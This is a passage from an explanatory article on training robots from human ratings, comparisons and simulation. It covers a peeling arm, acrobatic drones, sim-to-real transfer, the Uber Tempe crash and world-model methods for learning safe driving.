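w_t\,\lVert c_t - (a_t - b_t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert c_t\rVert^2
$$

The second term keeps the corrections small, so the arm never strays far from what it learned by copying.

Every rating used to train the policy was of a demonstration, and the learner's own strokes were scored only to measure the results.

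### Ratings, not comparisons

These judgments are one expert's ratings on a fixed scale. The expert never chose between two strokes, so the method does not use the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model learns to predict the ratings by minimizing squared error.

The expert rated the thickness of the peel twice a second, using six categories that a table converted into numbers between 0 and 1. Each whole stroke also got a mark from 0 to 9, where 0 meant "discard", 3 meant "too short" and 9 meant "long, thin". A stroke with a mark above 3 counted as a success.

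For potatoes, the score for each moment is weighted 75% on thickness and 25% on the stroke's overall mark. For example, a slightly thick moment (0.5) in a stroke marked "long, thick" (0.8) scores 0.575. If the knife takes off an excessively thick slice, that moment scores 0 even if the rest of the stroke looks good.

Comparisons could replace these ratings with little change to the second stage. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no fixed zero, but adding a constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division. Lin and colleagues suggest rankings as a future improvement. The policy learned a single expert's idea of a good peel. Comparisons would also make it easier to combine several people's views, since people often disagree about what a mark of 7 means.

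Weighting recorded actions also avoids a problem from the first section, where the policy searches for behaviour that the reward model overrates. Here the scores only set how closely the policy copies actions that a person has already performed. An error in the reward model can make the robot copy a mediocre stroke too closely, but it can't make the robot search for a strange new one that scores well.

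### What the ratings gained

Lin and colleagues compared the cloned policy with several ways of fine-tuning it. Each success rate comes from five trials, and the scores are average marks out of 9:

| Training | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Both kinds of rating | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Thickness only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
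| Overall mark only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |

The largest gain in success was 40 percentage points, on apples, where the cloned policy succeeded in three of five trials and the fine-tuned policy in all five. If fine-tuning made no difference, there would still be a 22% chance that both failures occurred with the cloned policy. The scores are better evidence, because a mark out of 9 gives more information than a pass or a fail, and the average score on apples nearly doubled.

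The finished policies succeeded in all ten tests on each kind of produce they had trained on, which gives a 95% interval of 72% to 100% for each success rate. Cloning alone had already reached 100% on cucumbers. On produce absent from training, the success rates were 50% for the cucumber policy on courgettes, 90% for the apple policy on pears and 80% for the potato policy on daikon radishes.

For potatoes, increasing the recorded strokes from 100 to 200 raised the average score from 4.4 to 5.9 and used about 17 more potatoes. Rating the strokes then raised the score to 7.3 without any new recordings. Both gains were measured in only a handful of tests, but rating existing demonstrations looks worthwhile once a team has enough of them for the policy to work most of the time.

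Rating also takes work, since a 46-second stroke rated twice a second needs about 90 thickness labels. To keep this manageable, Lin and colleagues rate a small amount of data by hand and use the reward model to label the rest.

### What a demonstration costs

Before recording the training data, Lin and colleagues tried several ways of producing a good stroke. They collected ten strokes on cucumbers with each. The times are for successful strokes only:

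| Method | Success | Average score | Seconds per stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning program with human corrections | 20% | 1.8 | 50 |
| Virtual-reality controllers | 20% | 2.1 | 69.5 |
| SpaceMouse | 100% | 8.5 | 46 |
| Moving the arm by hand | 100% | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| Replaying the hand-guided strokes | 0% | 1.6 | – |

A SpaceMouse is a desktop knob that the operator pushes and twists to steer the arm. If failed strokes took as long as successful ones, getting one usable stroke would take nearly six minutes with virtual-reality controllers and 46 seconds with the SpaceMouse. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to unsteady hands and noisy tracking.

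Moving the arm by hand was more than three times as fast as using the SpaceMouse, but the recorded motions did not work when replayed, even after tuning. The recordings captured the knife's path but not how stiffly the arm should hold that path against the produce.

Hand guidance can be the best choice when force matters less. In *DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten people did five tasks with a robot arm and hand, such as unplugging a USB stick and typing. When people moved the arm directly, they collected 3.2 times as many successful demonstrations as with phone-based tracking, and 17.2 times as many as with a system that used only cameras. A policy trained on such demonstrations moved a cube successfully 90% of the time, though moving a cube tolerates far more error than peeling a potato.

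Another approach to contact-heavy work is to let the operator feel the object. *FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scissor-shaped gripper that passes contact forces directly to the operator's fingers. People using it without a robot collected demonstrations about 29% more efficiently than with the best alternative. It was also 18% better than the alternatives for controlling a robot remotely, although remote operators can't feel the object.

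The 400 training strokes would use 66 pieces of produce and, at 46 seconds each, take about five hours, not counting the time between strokes. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a simpler placement task took 48 seconds per demonstration including resets, so 150 demonstrations took two hours. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports much higher overheads for teleoperation, which occupied two people and produced only 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour. At that rate, five hours of peeling would take about 22 person-hours.

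### What the recordings could not reveal

Ratings can only help the robot choose among the strokes that operators recorded, which is the coverage problem described earlier. The best of those strokes also roughly limit how well the robot can peel. That limit was high here because the SpaceMouse strokes on cucumbers averaged 8.5 out of 9.

A more serious limit is that the ratings can't show what the new policy will do once it has been trained. Lin and colleagues tried ten other ways of using them. Some left out one kind of rating, some made the ratings coarser, and others changed how the network learned from them. None of the ten beat plain cloning on either apples or potatoes, and eight never succeeded on an apple. One of those eight sounds almost the same as the method that worked. It kept only the highest-scoring moments and copied them equally.

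A designer could not have predicted these failures from the recordings. Lin and colleagues found them by running each policy on the arm with a knife. They tested all twelve policies, including the cloned one and the successful one, five times on each kind of produce, which comes to 120 trials. Offline training removed the learner's practice from *N* in the cost formula, but the tests remained, and many of them were of policies that peeled very badly.

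### Learning what is unsafe from recordings

A low mark for a thick peel indicates poor quality, and the ratings had no separate category for danger. PreSa, the method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026), learns from a fixed set of clips with separate labels for which of two clips does the task better and whether each clip is safe.

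PreSa has no reward model and gives each clip a DPO-style score *s*, which rises as training makes the policy more likely to act that way. With *y* = 1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one, the policy's agreement with a safety label is

$$
p = \sigma\big(y\,(s - \bar{s})\big)
$$

where *s̄* is the average score and *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in DPO. A clip that scores 2 above average gives an agreement of 0.88 if it is safe and 0.12 if it is unsafe. Training fits the preferences as well as it can while keeping the average agreement above a threshold, usually 0.9 or 0.95. Whenever the average falls short, the safety labels automatically count for more.

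All of PreSa's tests were in simulation. With a program supplying the labels, it kept its average cost within the safety limit on 31 of 38 benchmark tasks. On the worst of the other seven, which involved a hopping robot, the cost was almost six times the limit.

People supplied the labels for two driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn, and judged 87% and 83% of the resulting drives safe. A policy trained on a single overall preference reached 80% and 73%. With 30 drives per task, the totals are 51 safe drives against 46, a difference that could be luck. Even the policy with the higher scores drove unsafely about one time in seven, which is too often for a robot using a knife.

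Gong and colleagues acknowledge that good results on recorded data do not guarantee safety in the situations the new policy leads to. They offer a proof that the measured agreement approaches its true value as the data grow. But the proof assumes that new clips come from the same source as the recorded ones, and a newly trained policy is a different source, so the proof can't replace a test.

The method also needs recordings of unsafe behaviour. For the driving tasks, Gong and colleagues obtained varied recordings by training policies in the simulator and saving unfinished versions. When they removed pairs in which both clips were unsafe or only the preferred one was, the average cost on eight tasks rose from 0.81 to 1.77 times the limit. The filtering also left less data, which may explain part of the rise.

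*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of unsafe recordings because they are hard to collect in the real world. It starts from a policy that already performs well and fine-tunes it on 100 safe recordings and 20 unsafe ones. The result stayed within the safety limit on 11 of 12 simulated tasks. On a peeling robot, 20 unsafe recordings would mean 20 strokes in which the knife slipped or dug in. Lin and colleagues suggest reusable artificial produce to reduce food waste, and an operator could also use it to stage those slips with nobody near the blade.

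## Acrobatic drones trained in simulation

Using artificial produce would save potatoes, but the arm would still have to make every stroke. With a physics simulator, a program that calculates how bodies move under given forces, the robot can be trained without moving. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) at the University of Zurich used comparisons to teach a small simulated drone to fly vertical loops. All the practice, including the crashes, took place in the simulator. The finished policies then flew a real drone without further training.

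### Why early attempts at a loop end in a crash

A quadrotor's four rotors all push towards the top of the drone, so when it is upside down they push it towards the ground. To fly a circular loop of radius *r*, it must cross the top at a speed of at least

$$
v = \sqrt{r\,g}
$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For a loop with a radius of one metre, that is 3.1 metres per second. At exactly this speed, gravity alone bends the drone's path into the circle. A slower drone drops inside the circle, and more thrust only drives it down faster. Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, planned their loops with a 10% margin above this speed.

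Merk and colleagues found that policies in training often got no further than half a flip, which leaves the drone upside down. Their drone can produce thrust equal to 6.5 times its weight. Without drag, an upside-down drone at full thrust two metres above the floor would hit it at 17 metres per second after about a quarter of a second, too soon for an operator who needs half a second to react.

Kaufmann and colleagues also trained entirely in simulation, partly to protect the drone from half-trained policies. They needed no human judgments because the policy learned, through DAgger, to imitate a planning program that followed a preset path using the simulated drone's exact state. Their real drone flew loops and barrel rolls at up to three times the acceleration of gravity. But someone had to specify the path in advance, which is hard to do for a loop that should look graceful.

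### A thousand comparisons of simulated clips

The Zurich method follows the usual loop and uses PPO as the learning algorithm. It begins with an exploration phase like PEBBLE's, in which the simulated drone earns reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. This phase would probably destroy many real drones, but in the simulator 50 drones practise at once and crashes do no physical damage.

Each comparison shows two 1.25-second clips. The software picks some pairs at random and others because its reward models give conflicting predictions about them. In separate experiments, a program and a person each judged 1,000 pairs. The program chose whichever clip scored higher on a hand-designed reward, which favoured speed around the circle and penalised sideways drift and jerky commands.

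The only annotator had also designed that reward. The annotator saw 1,064 pairs and answered "I can't tell" for 64 pairs, which the software replaced. Training and judging together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

Each policy trained for 30 million steps. At the real drone's rate of 50 commands a second, that would take 167 hours of flight, or about a week, not counting stops to charge the battery. The pairs the annotator compared contained about 44 minutes of footage.

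### Five reward models instead of one

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for how little evidence the scores may be based on. Merk and colleagues' method, REC (Reward Ensemble under Confidence), trains five reward models and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

For each moment of a clip, the software calculates the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. The means add up to the clip's total, *μ*. The squared standard deviations add up to the square of its uncertainty, *σ*. The predicted chance that the judge prefers clip A to clip B is

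$$
P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)
$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean.

Suppose clip A totals 1.5 and clip B totals 0.5, as in the first section's example, where Bradley-Terry predicted a 73% chance of A. REC predicts 92% if *σ* is 0.5 for both clips, but only 64% if *σ* is 2. If the judge picks B, the penalty is 2.5 in the confident case and 1.0 in the uncertain one, so a surprising answer about unfamiliar behaviour changes the scores less.

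The formula assumes that the uncertainty at each moment is independent of the others. But neighbouring moments of a loop look much alike, so a model that overrates one will probably overrate the next. The true uncertainty about a whole clip is therefore probably larger than *σ*.

The five models could also start to agree too closely, which would make the measure useless. To prevent this, training pulls their average standard deviation towards a fixed target. Before each update, the software also tests every model on the newest comparisons and restarts the worst one from scratch.

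The policy gets a random bonus, averaging about 0.8 standard deviations, wherever the models disagree. This draws the drone towards kinds of flight that nobody has judged yet, which produces useful clips for the next round. Seeking out such behaviour would be too risky on a real robot.

### What the 88.4% measures

These are the best test scores during training on the loop, averaged over three runs, with a program answering the comparisons:

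| Training | Score | Standard deviation | Share of designed reward's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed reward | 432 | 191 | 100% |
| Standard preference method | 239 | 158 | 55.2% |
| + uncertainty formula | 281 | 187 | 65.0% |
| + bonus for disagreement | 154 | 174 | 35.6% |
| + restarts (full REC) | 382 | 81 | 88.4% |

The program that answered the comparisons used the designed reward, so the 88.4% measures how well REC recovered a known formula from 1,000 answers. It does not measure how well REC captures human taste. This was easy to miss in the first version of the paper, titled *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*. The revised title drops the word "human".

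The scores also vary widely between runs. The gap between REC and the standard method is only 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. Merk and colleagues credit the uncertainty formula and the bonus with the largest gains, but on the drone the score fell by 127 points when they added the bonus and rose by almost 230 when they added the restarts. A simulated walking task with less variation gives better evidence for REC, which reached 88% of the designed reward's score there, compared with 77% for the standard method.

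The policy trained on human answers has no comparable score, and the annotator chose which version of it to fly. Excluding ties, the annotator agreed with the designed reward on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, where chance would give 50%. Merk and colleagues conclude that the designed reward misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement could come from inconsistent answers, and the paper does not report whether the annotator would answer the same way twice. The paper also suggests that comparisons let non-experts specify new skills, but this is hard to judge because the annotator had designed the reward.

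### From the simulator to a real drone

A real 220-gram drone flew repeated loops using policies trained in four ways: with the designed reward, with the standard preference method, with REC using a program's answers, and with REC using human answers. A fifth policy, trained on human comparisons with the same settings, flew a vertical figure-eight for which nobody had written a reward. The paper doesn't report how many flights were made or how many failed, so the flights show that the policies can transfer to a real drone but not how reliably. They also don't show which method is better, since even the standard one flew the loop.

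Training in simulation suits drone flight because engineers can write equations for most of the relevant physics. The simulator combines standard equations of motion with a thrust model corrected using data, and it doesn't have to model contact with solid objects because the drone is in mid-air. The policy receives the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation as numbers, so the rendered images only have to be good enough for a person to judge the loop's shape.

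A simulator doesn't have to be perfect, either. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish errors in the simulator from the difference they make to a given policy *π*, which they call the performance gap:

$$
G(\pi) = \lvert J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \rvert
$$

Here *J* is the policy's expected score. A policy that tolerates errors in friction or mass can have a small gap even in a crude simulator.

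Developers often encourage this tolerance by varying the simulator's parameters during training, a technique called domain randomisation. Merk and colleagues do not mention using it, but *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the robotics company Figure relied on it to teach its humanoid to walk. Figure simulated thousands of robots at once, each with different physical properties, and exposed them to varied terrain, slips and shoves. A few hours of computing produced years of simulated practice. Ten real robots then walked using the same network, with no adjustments.

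Figure used a designed reward rather than human comparisons. The reward scored how closely the robot matched examples of human walking, along with its speed, power use and resistance to disturbances. In its account, Figure does not report the number of falls, and it concedes that a policy trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots".

### Contact, soft materials and people

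Walking is easier to simulate than handling most objects because "the floor doesn't do anything", as the robotics executive Brian Machado puts it (quoted in Lee, 2026, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*). Lee contrasts the floor with a rope, a balloon and a half-full glass of wine.

Contact is difficult to simulate even with hard objects. Real surfaces deform under pressure, and they can switch between sticking and slipping. Simulators usually replace this behavior with simplified contact points and friction so that they run quickly. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can exploit the resulting errors to score well in simulation, much as they exploit flaws in a reward model.

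Very small errors can matter. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) reports testing a simulation-trained gripper policy on a table 6 mm higher than expected. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With a flexible gripper, the same policy lifted the object in 63.3% of attempts and triggered a stop in 16.7%. As with the springy controller in the insertion study, softer hardware made the mistakes that remained after training less harmful.

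People are even harder to simulate. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated people typically follow preset movements with a few basic reactions, and a policy can learn to take advantage of them.

Comparing rendered flights adds another difficulty. In an earlier version of the drone paper, Merk and colleagues note that annotators can't directly see thrust, rotation speed or energy use, so training may produce loops that look good but are inefficient. The camera angle can also bias the answers. Merk and colleagues suggest showing several views and displaying control data beside the video, both of which are easy to add in a simulator.

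If the real robot moves differently from the simulated one, some of the human judgments are also no longer useful. An annotator may have preferred a grip that looks secure in the simulator but slips in reality, and more comparisons in the same simulator would not reveal the mistake.

### What a person still has to feel

*PrioriTouch*, the method for robots that touch people, does its trial and error in a digital twin, but the robot still learns from the person what hurts. If someone says "my stomach hurts a bit," the software slightly lowers its force limit for the abdomen before it searches the twin.

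The starting limits come from published pain thresholds and a survey of 98 adults about where they would accept a robot's touch. These limits are deliberately cautious, but survey answers can differ from how a touch feels, and comfort changes with posture, clothing and fatigue. The person therefore still has to experience some unwelcome contact and describe it.

Each search took about 52 seconds on average, and the time fell to around 30 seconds as the estimates improved. In a bed-bathing study, seven of eight participants preferred *PrioriTouch* to a simpler rule that prioritized the contact that most exceeded its limit. Average comfort was already high under the simpler rule, at 4.65 out of 5, and rose to 4.82 with *PrioriTouch*. None of the eight had visible mobility limitations, so the study provides little evidence about the people most likely to need such a robot.

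### Will most robot practice move into simulation?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that robots will develop as language models did. Language models first learned by imitating text, then became more reliable through reinforcement learning, where a program scores whole attempts by their results. Robot policies still learn mainly by imitation, supplemented by human corrections, and Vedder considers it untenable for people to correct a robot on every new task until it is reliable. Vedder therefore expects reinforcement learning to take over, and is confident that it will run in traditional physics simulators built to match real scenes, not in simulators learned from recordings.

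Some companies are investing in the same idea. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announces that the simulation company SceniX has joined the firm to turn single physical tasks into many simulated variations. It presents this as a way to find failures earlier and reduce costly hardware experiments, though World Labs has an obvious interest in promoting the approach.

Vedder is right that corrections take more human time as a robot improves, but a shortage of that time doesn't make simulators more accurate. Paxton (2026) says in *Ep#101* of the RoboPapers podcast that reinforcement learning has yet to deliver strong results in robot manipulation because the tasks are hard to simulate accurately.

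Lee goes further and treats manipulation in general as beyond current simulators, which is too pessimistic. Aljalbout and colleagues list successful transfers in assembly and in rearranging objects on a table. Lee's main example, a hand that learned to hold a hammer awkwardly, is also weak evidence of a transfer problem because the hand existed only in a simulator. A person comparing clips might well have rejected the grip.

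The cutting robot described earlier did best when its training combined simulation with a few real demonstrations, which suggests a compromise. Real practice can also take less time than Vedder's argument implies, since VLAC's arms trained with 200 rollouts per task. Vedder's prediction looks sound for flight, walking and some work with rigid parts, but premature for soft objects and people.

### The costs that remain

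With simulation, the cost formula from the first section becomes

$$
C = C_{\text{build}} + C_{\text{compute}} + M\,t_{\text{judge}}\,c_{\text{judge}} + N_{\text{real}}\big[(t_{\text{run}} + t_{\text{reset}})(c_{\text{robot}} + c_{\text{attendant}}) + pD\big]
$$

where *C*<sub>build</sub> is the cost of building the simulator and *N*<sub>real</sub> counts only the rollouts on hardware. The judging costs as much as before.

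Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models* that building a simulator that captures whatever determines success is labour-intensive. In the first section's invented example, each real rollout cost four dollars, including expected damage. If an engineer earning 60 dollars an hour spent two weeks on a simulator, it would have to replace 1,200 rollouts to pay for itself. SPEAR's drawer task took only 364 rollouts, too few to justify the work. A week of continuous flight by a drone that keeps crashing would easily justify it, and Merk and colleagues could build on existing drone software and reuse it for the figure-eight.

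Checking how well a policy transfers from simulation to a real drone also takes real trials, because nobody can calculate the performance gap without measuring the policy's score on hardware. Twenty flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 14%, at 95% confidence. A hundred would rule out rates above 3%.

Those flights carry their own risk. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a transferred policy can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. An arm that learns on hardware has performed hundreds of real rollouts by the end of training, which gives its operators some idea of how it fails, whereas a drone's operators have only simulated results to go on before its first real flight.

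## A car that learns from drives that never took place

A car's mistake on a public road endangers people who never agreed to take part, whereas the first real flight of a drone trained in simulation mostly endangers the drone. This danger makes comparisons hard to collect. The most direct way to teach a reward model that mounting the pavement is worse than braking late is to have people compare clips of both, but filming those clips on a real road would require letting the car mount the pavement.

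Road tests can kill even when the car is supposed to drive well. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was behind the wheel to correct the driving software's mistakes. Uber was not training the car from comparisons or letting it experiment, so the crash is evidence about human supervision, which a car learning on the road would also need.

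### The operator in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour and that its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake at full strength if doing so could no longer prevent a crash.

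The only remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with one second left. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and research cited by the NTSB suggests that they get worse as the machine improves, an effect called automation complacency.

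Uber had also removed other protections. A few months before the crash, it had cut each car's crew from two people to one. During tests it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Having a person watch and intervene worked well for the robot arms described earlier, but a car at 45 miles per hour covers 20 metres a second, which leaves its operator little time to react. A car that was still learning would also make mistakes far more often than Uber's did, which might keep the operator alert but would give them many more to catch.

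### Driving inside a world model

With a world model, people can compare clips of bad driving that no car has performed. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) use this idea in DROPJ, a method they present in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They tested it only in a top-down racing game, which stood in for the real world, and counted driving onto the grass or kerb as unsafe.

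The method has four stages:

1. A world model learns from 600 recorded drives. One network compresses each picture of the track into 32 numbers, a second predicts how these numbers change after each steering, accelerator or brake command, and a third turns the prediction back into a picture.
2. A person drives inside the world model with the arrow keys, seeing only predicted pictures. Ten drives took about five minutes and included deliberate trips onto the grass.
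3. Software cuts these imagined drives into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe. If both are, the person also picks the better one or calls a tie.
4. A reward model learns from the answers, and the car uses it to plan. The software tries many sequences of commands in the world model, chooses the one with the highest predicted score, carries out its first few commands in the game and then plans again.

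If each recorded drive lasted about 30 seconds, as the imagined ones did, the 600 drives add up to five hours.

### How a reason changes the scores

A plain comparison tells the reward model which clip won but not whether it won because the other car left the road or because it was a little slow. DROPJ records the difference by changing the target *μ*, the probability that the reward model should give to clip A winning. If A is safe and B is not, *μ* is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers A, *μ* is only 0.75. For ties, and for pairs in which both clips are unsafe, it is 0.5. Training minimises

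$$
-\mu \ln P(A \succ B) - (1-\mu)\ln\big[1 - P(A \succ B)\big]
$$

This penalty is smallest when the predicted probability equals *μ*. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that happens when the two clips' totals differ by

$$
R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}
$$

With a target of 0.75, the penalty is lowest when the two totals differ by 1.1, and it rises if they move further apart. With a target of 1, the penalty keeps falling as the difference grows, so training keeps pushing the totals apart. The points a car loses by driving onto the grass can therefore come to exceed anything it gains by going faster.

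Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that reward models trained this way prioritize safety, in the sense that safety answers have more influence on the scores when the model is uncertain. The proof does not bound how often the trained car will leave the road.

### Better driving and safer driving

The main alternative to comparisons was to label single moments as good, unsafe or neutral. A label takes much less time than a comparison, so Kazantzidis and colleagues matched the methods by human time. From about 20 minutes of feedback onwards, cars trained on comparisons drove considerably better than cars trained on labels. The time needed to reach each method's best result was similar:

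| Feedback | Seconds per answer | Answers | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on single moments | 1.7 | 2,205 | 61 |
| Comparisons | 7.1 | 500 | 59 |
| Comparisons, ties allowed | 7.4 | 500 | 62 |
| Comparisons with safety reasons | 7.9 | 500 | 66 |

Cars trained on plain comparisons drove onto the grass about as much as cars trained on labels. The safety questions took less than a second per answer and greatly reduced the time the cars spent on the grass. The cars now slowed down for bends, but they collected fewer points than cars trained on comparisons with ties.

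Chance would rarely produce a safety difference this large over ten test drives per method. But the tests used each method's best model, and one person had given nearly all the answers. A second person later repeated all the comparisons with safety reasons, and the car trained on them never touched the grass in its tests.

Of the 600 pairs that both people saw, they both skipped 172, because the world model had garbled the pictures or the choice was unclear. Excluding skipped pairs, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs that involved unsafe driving and 23% of the rest. Disagreements about unsafe driving matter more. The car still drove fairly well and stayed on the road when Kazantzidis and colleagues falsified 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but the method failed when they falsified more than 15% of the answers about unsafe driving.

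Results were more mixed in a harder version of the game, which added potholes and other cars. This version took 1,500 comparisons at about nine seconds each, or nearly four hours of judging. Each kind of danger had its own target, so a designer could rank the dangers. With only potholes added, setting the safety targets above the ordinary target reduced contact with both grass and potholes. With other cars added too, the same setting led to fewer collisions but more driving over grass and potholes. Lowering the target for collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because other cars pushed it into them.

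### Software that invents the clips

DROPJ builds on ReQueST, a method in which software searches the world model for clips worth judging. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) had the software look for four kinds of clip: ones on which several reward models disagreed, ones with very high predicted scores, ones with very low predicted scores, and ones unlike anything judged before. The high-scoring clips can expose behaviour that the reward model overrates. In the earlier example of the arm and the cup, a person could watch an imagined gripper ram an imagined cup and correct the score before a real arm tried it.

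DeepMind (2019) described ReQueST as able to train a reward model "to detect unsafe states without visiting them". In one test, on a simple map with a goal and a trap, its reward model learned to recognise every unsafe position, and the finished agent never entered the trap. With methods limited to real behaviour from the training map, the reward models never learned about the trap, and the agents failed 75% of the time.

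The map made this unusually easy because the software could place the agent anywhere without working out how it got there. Reddy and colleagues expected the test to fail if the clips had to follow the learned rules of motion. In their other driving test, which used the same racing game as DROPJ, clips that followed those rules worked best, so the quality of the world model mattered. A program, rather than a person, answered all the questions.

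Inventing clips is slow as well. In the DROPJ study, each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to compute, and a person would have waited about four hours for the 75 clips used for ReQueST's best result. The five minutes of driving by hand replaced that computing. The driving may also have improved the car's score, but the evidence was weak.

### Nine hundred falls

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test of ReQueST with real people and a three-dimensional game. They trained an agent to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide recordings for training a world model. The contractors then gave feedback in two further rounds, which took ten hours in all. They watched imagined clips and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing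 at each moment. A curve gives more information than a comparison but takes about 90 seconds per clip.

Even in the best case, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning fell off the platform more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced the number of unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the platform. The remaining unsafe events were all mistakes by the contractors, who had been told to stay on the platform. The trained ReQueST agent rarely fell, but it collected only two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

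In a physical system, each contractor's mistake would have been a real accident. Rahtz and colleagues did not try very hard to prevent these falls, and they think more careful contractors could nearly eliminate them. When they removed every recording with a fall and retrained the system, the agent was about as safe as before.

The method would have two problems outside a game. Planning 15 seconds of play took about 15 minutes on 50 machines, which is 60 times too slow for a moving car. Rahtz and colleagues also chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the game itself and seeing which did best. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in the real world, where those runs would be the risky trials the method was supposed to avoid.

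### What the exploration cost

MoP-RL, the world-model method by Liu and colleagues from the first section, asks for comparisons instead of a label for every moment. It also keeps updating the reward model as the robot acts, so later clips show what the planner currently considers good. In simulation, it needed far fewer rollouts than PEBBLE once it had a world model. Getting the world model took many more:

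| Task | Method | Exploratory rollouts | Training rollouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Maze | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Scratching an itch | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | average reward −46.1 |
| Scratching an itch | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | average reward −26.9 |

In the maze, MoP-RL used 1,030 rollouts and PEBBLE used 350. But if several users shared the world model and PEBBLE had to explore again for each of them, MoP-RL would use fewer rollouts in total from the fourth user onwards. On the itch-scratching task, MoP-RL scored better than PEBBLE but used ten times as many rollouts.

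The exploration was random movement in the maze and a deliberate search for unfamiliar situations in the itch task. Neither is acceptable for a car in traffic or a robot touching someone's arm. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording people doing tasks they would do anyway, which adds no accidents. Ordinary drivers could supply many such recordings, but most of their driving is uneventful.

### Who records the danger?

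A network trained on recordings without crashes has little basis for predicting a crash. If it generated video of a drive into a parked van, the car might pass through the van or the picture might dissolve into noise. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore recommend that the recordings include past failures or controlled versions of them, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

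For their own recordings, the researchers played the racing game themselves and sometimes drove unsafely on purpose. They describe DROPJ's training as having no unsafe moments, compared with about 50,000 steps on the grass for a car trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. But they start counting after the recordings are finished, so the true figure for DROPJ is above zero. The reduction in unsafe driving is probably still large, because the recordings contained only 600,000 steps in total and most of the driving was safe.

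The platform experiment suggests that a system can sometimes learn to avoid accidents without recordings of them. The contractors had walked close to the edge, so the world model could show the approach to a fall. When giving feedback, they were instructed to give the lowest score to any clip in which the agent got too close, whether or not it fell. The agent could therefore learn to keep away from the edge without the model having to predict what lay beyond it.

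This works only when danger can be seen coming. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which is safe until the gripper opens. A child who runs out from behind a parked van gives a car almost as little warning.

Training the car in the racing game took surprisingly few recorded drives. With 25 drives instead of 600, the world model could barely reproduce a bend, yet the car trained with safety reasons drove only slightly worse. With ten drives it could hardly plan at all. However, the car only had to learn a simple rule, roughly that grey is road and green is grass, and it drove much worse when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed both colours.

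Recording an event is also not enough if the software can't represent it. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the cars' operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The software still couldn't assign crossing the road as a goal to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. A world model has no such built-in rule, but it can still predict an event badly if the event is very rare in its training data.

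### Rating paths through recorded scenes

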